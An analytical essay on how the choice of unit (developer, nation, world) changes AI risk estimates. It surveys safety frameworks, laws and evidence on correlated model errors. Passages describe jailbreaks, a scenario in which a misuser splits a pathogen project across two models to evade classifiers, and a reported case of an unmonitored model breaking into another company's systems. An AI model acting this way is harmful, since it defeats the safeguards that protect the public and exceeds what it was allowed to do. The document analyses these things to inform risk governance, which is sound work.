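# The unit of analysis in AI risk scenarios, from one developer to the whole world

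## What a unit of analysis is and why it changes the answer

In the social sciences, the unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour or condition a study describes, such as a person, a firm, a state or the whole international system. Studies of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) need one too. An analyst may ask how likely one company's model is to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, how exposed one country is to such attacks, or how much damage all the world's models will do together. These are different risks, and a precaution that reduces one can increase another. The unit's boundary separates what the analyst sets out to explain from what the analyst takes as given.

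### Risk scenarios and the choices behind them

A risk scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard, such as a model's skill at finding flaws in software, to a harm, such as money stolen from a bank. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put a number on such a sequence by multiplying three quantities:

risk = how often something sets the sequence off × the chance that it then runs to its end × the size of the harm

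For cyberattacks, they split the first quantity into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They estimate the chance of success for each tactic the attack requires and measure the harm in dollars. They do this first for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much AI raises each factor.

Filling in that formula requires four choices. The analyst has to decide whose behaviour the scenario explains, which might be that of one model's users or of every attacker with access to any model. The analyst must also decide what to hold fixed, meaning what to assume won't change in response to what the unit does. Holding the number of attackers fixed, for example, assumes that a more capable model attracts no new ones. The harm term depends on whose losses count, which might be those of the company's customers, a country's residents or everyone. Every term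 also depends on the period covered, because a year of stolen money and a decade of declining trust in online banking add up to very different totals. On this last point, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

Some analysts state their boundary explicitly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic AI developer that runs its own models internally, and sets the system boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation. That boundary leaves out how a rival might respond to the developer's precautions. Moving the boundary can also change how a safeguard is classified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorts safety research into areas, gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions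 about bioweapons. Which area the filter belongs to depends on whether the system is taken to be the language model alone or to include the filter.

Three kinds of document come up repeatedly in debates about AI risk, and each has its own unit of analysis. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its own models. A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and governing AI in its national interest. A global catastrophic risk assessment studies threats that could cause severe harm across the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similar but covers only general-purpose AI.

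### Units, causes and the power to act

The unit of analysis is distinct from the cause of a harm and from the actor able to address it, though the three are easy to confuse. Suppose thieves use a company's model to rob banks. The unit might be the country whose banks lose the money. The cause might be competitive pressure to release the model quickly, and the actor best placed to stop the thefts might be a cloud provider or the banks themselves.

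This confusion is decades old in international relations. Moul (1973) noted that writers in the field commonly use "level of analysis" and "unit of analysis" interchangeably, and followed that usage. *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007) proposes separating the terms, using "level" for how to study something and "unit" for what to study.

Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, shows why the distinction matters in practice. If levels are places where causes lie, a researcher can combine them fairly simply by putting variables from several levels into one model. A study of whether two states will fight can include both how democratic the pair is and how democratic the world is on average. If levels are the entities under study, the researcher can't combine them this simply, because findings about states and findings about the international system are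 about different things. Ray adds that some units, such as the international system, have no purposes or goals and do not act at all.

The same is true of "the world" in a study of AI risk. A catastrophe can affect the whole world, but only the people, companies and governments in it can decide to avoid one. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how failures can compound when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) interact. Limiting those failures will take interventions that no single party can make.

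### Waltz's images and Singer's levels

The idea of levels entered international relations through Kenneth Waltz's preparation for an oral examination. In the spring of 1951 Waltz, then a student at Columbia University, had a few weeks to read a large literature and could not make sense of it. He later told Halliday and Rosenberg in *Interview with Ken Waltz* (1998) that the writers were talking past each other because some placed the major causes in individuals, some in states and some in the international system. Waltz wrote these three levels down on a piece of paper.

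In *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted theories of the causes of war into three "images". The first traces war to human behaviour, the second to the internal structure of states, and the third to international anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. Waltz gave the third a special place as the framework within which states act. On this view, states balance against one another even when none is malevolent, because each has to look after its own security. Waltz first used the word "levels" but dropped it because people who think in levels slip into treating the choice of level as a matter of convenience or taste, and that reason still applies.

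Two years later the political scientist J. David Singer shifted the question from where causes lie to which entity a study describes. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, compares this choice to choosing a map projection. Distortion increases towards the poles on a Mercator map and towards the equator on a polar projection, but each is useful to somebody. The researcher has to decide where distortion will do the least damage.

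Singer then set out the distortions of each level. A researcher who studies the whole system sees the broad pattern, but tends to exaggerate the system's pull on states and to discount their effect on it. States come to look alike, as "black boxes" or "billiard balls" whose insides don't matter. Such a researcher can correlate outside pressures with what states do, and has trouble showing that the one caused the other. Studying states one at a time gives richer detail and better causal explanation, at the price of much harder work. It also exaggerates the differences between states and invites parochialism, in which the author's own country has the virtues and its adversaries the vices. (Singer found plenty of this in American textbooks written since 1945.)

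Both distortions carry over to AI with little change. Someone analyzing the "AI race" tends to treat all developers as interchangeable, while someone analyzing a single developer, particularly someone who works there, tends to find it unusually careful.

Singer thought the two views could not be combined, at least not directly. For example, one claim is that the international system tends to split into two camps when its two strongest members are in conflict. Another is that a powerful state in conflict with a near-equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its side. The two claims concern much the same events, but a researcher would test them in different ways and would have to translate one into the terms of the other before combining them. For the same reason, Singer warned against changing level in the middle of a study.

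Ray is more hopeful than Singer. If we assume that leaders care most about staying in power, a single explanation can begin to cover both domestic politics and relations between states, and data on which state did what to which other state can be used to build up to claims about larger groups. Singer asked for this kind of translation between levels, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Neither accepts drawing a conclusion about one level directly from evidence about another.

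### Two errors of moving between levels

Logicians call one version of that mistake the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what holds for each part also holds for the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a team of investigators, which may be poor even if every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together.

AI agents provide a more exact example. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when run alone and yet form an unsafe system when run together. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but experiments give some idea. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained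 to follow the written principles that the company Anthropic gives its model Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that nobody had established that the single agents were faultless to begin with. The experiment therefore shows only that good conduct can deteriorate in a group, which is a weaker result than the proof but closer to practice.

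The ecological fallacy makes the opposite inference, from the group to its members. The classic demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used figures on birthplace and literacy from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 10 per cent of the foreign-born could not read and write, against about 3 per cent of the native-born. Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy therefore had a weak positive correlation of 0.118 (on a scale from −1 to +1). But when Robinson compared the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents across the 48 states, the correlation was −0.526. Across nine larger regions, it was −0.619.

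Changing the unit reversed the sign of the answer, even though the people were the same. A state's percentages show how many of its residents are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both. Immigrants had mostly settled in states where other residents read well, so someone who saw only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were the more literate group.

Comparing countries' records on AI can lead to the same mistake. If the countries with the strictest AI laws also reported the most AI accidents, a developer under strict laws would not necessarily have more accidents than one under lax laws. The strict countries might have more developers, or require them to report accidents.

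### Hou and Green's four levels

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, divide it into problems at four levels: the individual and family, the organisation, the nation and the world. Each level has its own values, and higher and lower levels influence each other. For example, national law constrains companies, and a powerful enough company can sway national policy.

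Hou and Green use social media moderation as their example. A company funded by advertising ranks posts by how much reaction they provoke, which serves its shareholders but can leave users in echo chambers. US law requires the company to remove only a few kinds of content, such as child sexual abuse material. The company can therefore obey every rule that applies to it while harm spreads, including in other countries. Hou and Green cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar. Aligning the company with national law would resolve the mismatch between company and nation, but not the one between that nation's law and the needs of people elsewhere. They see no feasible way to govern moderation worldwide, and offer the framework as a way to diagnose such problems.

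They go further and argue that unless alignment is consistent from top to bottom, the problem "squeezes out into the other levels", like water in a balloon. For example, a technique that aligned populations with their governments would strengthen oppressive governments and set nations further apart.

The balloon image overstates the case, because a squeezed balloon holds as much water as before, and Hou and Green offer no evidence that the total amount of misalignment stays constant when somebody reduces it in one place. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. The European Union's data protection law, made at a level between the nation and the world, has had a major influence on the whole internet. The evidence does support Großmann's more modest claim that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and that alignment has to be established again at each level. Both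 papers are about values, but simple arithmetic shows that the size of a risk can behave in the same way.

### One delayed release

A hypothetical developer, Company A, is about to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. They would make 100 attempts with it in the first year. Each attempt would have a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success would cost its victims $50 million, so the expected damage is $100 million. Company A considers waiting six months to build better safeguards. Criminals would then make 50 attempts in the rest of the year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the expected damage would fall to $25 million. If Company A counts only the damage done with its own model, the delay prevents $75 million in expected damage.

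A rival, Company B, already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards. Criminals make 100 attempts a year with that model and succeed 4 per cent of the time, causing an expected $200 million in damage. During the delay, the 50 attempts that criminals would have made with Company A's model move to Company B's, which raises the expected damage from Company B's model to $300 million. The expected total for both companies that year is $300 million without the delay and $325 million with it, so the delay now adds $25 million in expected damage.

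Company B is foreign, and during the six months it also wins $40 million of business that Company A would have had. If all the victims live in Company A's country, that country's government will put the cost of the delay at $65 million. For the world as a whole, the cost is $25 million again, because one country gains the $40 million that the other loses.

All these calculations hold Company B's safeguards fixed and stop after a year. Suppose the delay leads customers to demand the same protection from Company B, and in the second year the share of criminals' attempts that succeed using its model falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. On 100 attempts, that saves $150 million. If the unit of analysis is the whole world over two years, Company A was right to wait.

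## Risk analysis at the level of one developer

Developers use safety frameworks to make choices like Company A's, between releasing a model now and waiting for better safeguards. Most frameworks follow the same six steps. The developer chooses which threats to analyze, sets the level of capability at which each would become dangerous, tests its models against those levels, applies safeguards, judges how much risk remains and decides whether to go ahead. The unit of analysis is the company, and criminals, customers and rival developers enter mainly as assumptions about the conditions its models will operate in outside the company.

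### Biological weapons under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company analyzes each risk with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could contribute to the harm. The account for biological weapons starts with someone who wants such a weapon but lacks the skill to make it, and who gets that skill from an AI model.

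The policy has two thresholds, which also cover chemical weapons, because how much help is too much depends on who receives it. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take such a weapon from design to dissemination. A model crosses this threshold if it can do that specialist's job.

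For the higher threshold, Anthropic compares what the team could do using the model with what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A 2026 model therefore can't stay below the threshold merely because a rival already sells one just as capable.

Until October 2024, Anthropic named some of its tests in advance. It stopped because a fixed test can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and its staff now build their case from the evidence available at the time. An outside test of a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows what such evidence can look like. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes testing several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. Testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer, so they need the version without safeguards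 to measure capability and the others to measure the safeguards.

SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. It also found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full release safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio had the model for less than three weeks before it delivered its final report, four days before the release.

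Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic applies a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Separate AI models called classifiers scan requests and answers and block dangerous exchanges, and only trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards. Its 2024 plans for the package included the idea of having a cheap model skim conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. The plans also covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, since a thief could run the model without classifiers. Access to the weights would need more than one person's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

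At the higher threshold, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least this strength to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. It thinks the industry as a whole should do more, including adopting security at roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand the standard operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions. But Anthropic does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

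Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which its experts analyze the absolute risk left after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and argue whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk above which the company must stop. The formula that Murray and colleagues use would at least produce an expected loss to compare with such a limit. Without one, careful readers can accept every fact in a Risk Report and still disagree about whether a release is justified.

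Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for the company's plans. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

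### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins with a stricter filter on threats. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

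Each category has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's ratings for its November models, which are High for biological and chemical weapons and Critical for cyberattacks.

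OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, that reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company has to be that they work, which makes it hard to hold the company accountable.

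Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It defines the biological level by the harm that would follow. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to moderate resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework also has a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the 2025 revision of its framework, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks.

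These omissions matter more than differences in wording later in the frameworks. If a company leaves a threat off its list, its framework doesn't oblige it to test for that threat or to hold back a model because of it. The company may still do both under another policy, but a reader of the framework can't count on that.

In August 2026, after one of its research models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

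OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. On 1 September it was still applying the 2025 version, which its *Path to Astra* links to. Four weeks later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for training. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, keeps the old categories and levels. OpenAI has meanwhile changed much of what it does, so the published framework is now a poor guide to its practice.

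### Why the unit became the company

Early debate about AI safety was mostly about whether a given model was safe. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this question has no answer, because safety is not a property of a model. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by also stopping it from writing many legitimate ones.

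Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. Their argument supports looking beyond the model, but it gives no reason to stop at the developer, because the developer doesn't run most people's email filters. Choosing the developer as the unit of analysis also requires assuming that some important risks depend on things only the developer controls.

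The same model can pose different risks depending on what its developer has connected it to. In November 2026 OpenAI described how it handles a model in three stages, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. Employees then start using it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, even though the public still has no access. At public release, the number and variety of users increase again, and some will want to do harm.

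Whether a thief can copy a model's weights also depends on the company's locks, networks and hiring, which a test of the model can't measure. Risk depends on the developer's staff too. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what every insider, including the chief executive, can do with a model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring OpenAI's model when it got into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

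The unit of analysis in Anthropic's policy has changed over time. In 2023 a "safety level" could describe a model, but from October 2024 it described only a set of safeguards. The Risk Reports introduced in February 2026 cover the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions" together. One of the thresholds for automated research depends on whether AI progress has reached double the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and whether automation is a plausible cause, so it can't be assessed from a single model.

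In 2025 the policy scholars Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan applied this reasoning to regulation, proposing that the strictest rules apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, whichever models they produce. Most proposals at the time covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold soon becomes outdated, because developers can also make a model more capable after its main training or let it compute for longer before it answers. A rule for companies also covers internal use and security without disputes over what counts as a new model.

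The proposal's weakness is that a company's spending doesn't always reflect how dangerous its work is. A small company that cheaply adapts another developer's published model could fall below the spending threshold and still produce something that helps people make weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more convincing about harm that comes from how a company operates, but a rule about models is still useful for harm that comes from a capability alone.

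### Two laws built on the developer

Legislators have so far combined the two approaches. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, starts with the model, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It then places its strictest requirements on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, so violating their own framework can be illegal. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act also protects employees who report dangers, which makes sense only if the risk comes partly from how the company behaves.

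The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The strictest duties again depend on the model. They apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Under the code, the company behind such a model writes a framework, assigns responsibility for risk across its organisation, gives the people responsible enough resources and submits a report on each model. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

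Because of that list, OpenAI has already reversed one of its choices, at least on paper. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the two sets of rules. This document covers harmful manipulation, which the company had dropped from its own framework a year earlier. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents. Readers who want to know which risks either company assesses must now read both its own policy and its compliance documents.

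### Evidence, decisions and promises

The developer has evidence that outsiders can gather only by invitation. Its staff can run a model with the safeguards removed, read the logs of their colleagues' use and look at the model's internal activity. OpenAI's new monitoring inspects that activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announced that four outside research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

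Analyzing risk at the level of one developer also makes it clear who decides. If Anthropic releases a model that it should have held back, the public knows which two officers approved the risk assessment. An analysis of the whole world can't identify decision-makers in this way, because no one makes decisions for the whole world.

A developer can also make promises that others can check. Reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed testing. The explanation is reasonable, but the episode shows the limit of a voluntary promise, because a company can change a deadline it has missed.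 Since October 2024 the policy has also provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic now publishes many of its goals for better safeguards as targets, and says explicitly that it does not treat them as hard commitments.

Promises also need people to carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding the team would not have changed the text of the framework.

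SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, made the most detailed comparison of frameworks so far. In December 2025 it scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the leading practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Companies could therefore close part of the gap by learning from one another, but no developer had fully adopted the practices needed to close the rest.

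The study predates the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's complete rewrite in February, so its scores for individual companies are out of date. Updated scores could be higher or lower. Anthropic, for example, added regular Risk Reports and plans for outside review of them, but stopped specifying lists of controls for future models. SaferAI also graded companies' written frameworks, and a company can do better or worse in practice than its framework.

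### Harms outside the boundary

Even a framework with a perfect score would cover only one company. Suppose somebody who wants to make a pathogen uses two models. Developer A's model is highly capable and well guarded, while Developer B's is weakly guarded but not capable enough to cross any threshold. The person uses Developer B's model to break the project into laboratory questions that a student might ask, puts those questions to Developer A's model, and has Developer B's model assemble the answers. Developer A's classifiers flag nothing, and Developer B's tests correctly show that its model can't do the work alone, so neither company has made a mistake under its own framework.

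Better monitoring inside either company would help only a little. After a release, OpenAI investigates patterns of misuse across several accounts, which can expose somebody who splits a project among accounts. But its investigators see only OpenAI's accounts, and half of this project is on another company's computers. To find it, the two developers would have to share information about users who look harmless based on what each company knows.

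Thresholds miss slow harm for a different reason, which is that they are designed around large events. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's filter partly on these grounds, since it admits only named, measurable threats that are also instantaneous or irremediable. SB 53 similarly defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model's bad financial advice costs each of 500 million users $4 a year, the annual total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the limit and the losses do not carry over from one year to the next.

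Companies have reasons for limiting which harms their frameworks cover. A framework that tried to cover every harm would be hard to test and easy to ignore, and Anthropic says that it handles other risks through its usage policy and its research on social effects. But those efforts don't influence release decisions in the same way the framework does. A steady loss can continue through one release after another without the people who could stop it ever learning of it.

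Some effects appear only when many people use a model. Suppose a model tends to make the same subtle security error when it writes software. In one hospital's records system, the error is a bug that somebody will eventually fix. If half the hospitals in a country use software written with the model, an attacker who finds the error once can get into all of them. A test before release would give the same result in both cases, because the model is the same and testers can't vary the number of hospitals that depend on it.

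OpenAI tries its models out on employees first, which gives some warning of how they behave in real work. It gives much less warning about shared dependence, because an AI company's staff are few and unusually good at spotting a model's mistakes. Anthropic's Risk Reports revisit models already in use and could in principle cover such effects, but the evidence would be in the hospitals' purchasing and maintenance records, which a developer has no power to demand.

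## How the risks of several developers combine

Several developers can each stay below every threshold in their own safety frameworks and still take the same small chance of failure. The public faces the combined risk, which depends on how likely each developer is to fail and whether they tend to fail together.

### The chance that at least one fails

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year. Its chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − pᵢ. If the developers are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all N of them get through the year is the product of those N chances. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe:

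P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose that five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true one for any developer. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 4.9 per cent. Over ten years, the five developers run this 1 per cent risk fifty times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. Each developer's own risk over the decade is only 9.6 per cent. To keep the ten-year total for all five down to 1 per cent, each would have to cut its annual risk from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

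When developers' risks differ, the riskiest developer accounts for most of the total. If four developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year and a fifth has a 5 per cent chance, P is 5.4 per cent. If the first four all halve their risk, P falls only to 5.2 per cent, whereas halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 2.9 per cent.

The formula also treats each pᵢ as fixed, whatever the other developers do. In practice, a race could raise every pᵢ as new companies join, and a frightening near miss at one company might lower them all.

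### Failures that come together

Now suppose that the five developers all rely on the same safeguard, and that they fail together or not at all. P is then 1 per cent a year, the same as for a single developer. The probability that all five fail in the same year is also 1 per cent, whereas for five independent developers it is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Dependence makes failures more likely to happen together, but the expected number of failures is 0.05 a year in both cases.

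Whether it is worse for developers to fail together or independently depends on the harm. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 per cent if they always fail together and 4.9 per cent if they fail independently. If a single failure would be enough to end civilisation, the public is safer when they fail together, because the other four failures add no further harm. Independent failures are safer when society can absorb one failure but not several at once. For example, hospitals that lose one AI supplier can switch to another, unless all the suppliers have gone down for the same reason.

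Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose that half of each developer's 1 per cent comes from a cause that would hit all five and half from causes of its own. Compared with independence, P is then roughly two-fifths lower, at about 3 per cent, and the chance that all five fail in the same year is 50 million times higher, at about 0.5 per cent. A rough guess about dependence is enough for estimating the chance that anything goes wrong, because P must lie between the largest pᵢ and the sum of them all, or between 1 and 5 per cent here. The chance that all five fail together is far more sensitive to dependence, so estimating it requires more than a rough guess.

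Insurers care about this second question because a shared failure causes all the claims to arrive at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists several ways this could happen with AI. An attacker might poison data that every developer trains on, find a jailbreak that works on every model, or exploit a flaw in a standard that nearly all agents use to connect to other software. Malicious instructions might also spread from one AI agent to the next. The paper also notes that most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup with a second provider, which helps if that provider's models don't have the same weakness.

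### Evidence of shared weaknesses

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. On HELM, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random.

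Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

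They then had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms chose applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is due to shared error.

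Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge other models' answers. It found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers, about the same as between pairs of Google's Gemini models. Six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one, so errors do vary, but mostly between strong models and weak ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

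All these figures describe pairs, and how often every model fails at once can't be worked out from them. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence would predict, all three might still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and measures the gap. On a set of 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent amounts to only 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain. Chen compares this to the models that financiers use to price bundles of loans, which have similar trouble with many defaults at once.

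*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers who produced this evidence, is the most serious challenge to it. The paper reanalyzes the same two leaderboards, adjusting for some questions being harder than others. Much of the correlation between models' errors disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the only way to tell which questions were hard was to see which ones many models got wrong, so a blind spot common to all the models would also look like difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation emerged only after they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared error.

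This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the size of the combined risk. If one jailbreak defeats five developers' safeguards, the public suffers the same harm whether the five share a flaw or the attack is hard to stop. Buying from a wider range of developers helps with a flaw that only some of them have, but it doesn't help with an attack that all of them struggle to stop. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism about this remedy. In its simulated financial markets, AI traders that received misleading information made mistakes together, and using models from more providers did not address the main cause.

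Exam questions, forecasts and simulated trades are very different from catastrophes, and nobody has measured whether developers' defences against severe misuse fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes a first step by examining which alignment techniques share failure modes, though it covers only a sample of techniques. It recommends research on the techniques whose failures are least correlated with those of the leading ones. Few researchers have studied the wider question of whether systems that are safe individually are safe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work connecting AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on it.

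### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The formula treats catastrophes as accidents that strike each developer by chance. It leaves out criminals, who choose which model to use, and discoveries by one company that can protect everybody. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who provides them, offers a way to describe such cases. Economists had usually assumed that the total amount X of a public good was the sum of individual contributions xᵢ. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution (X = min xᵢ), just as a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution (X = max xᵢ).

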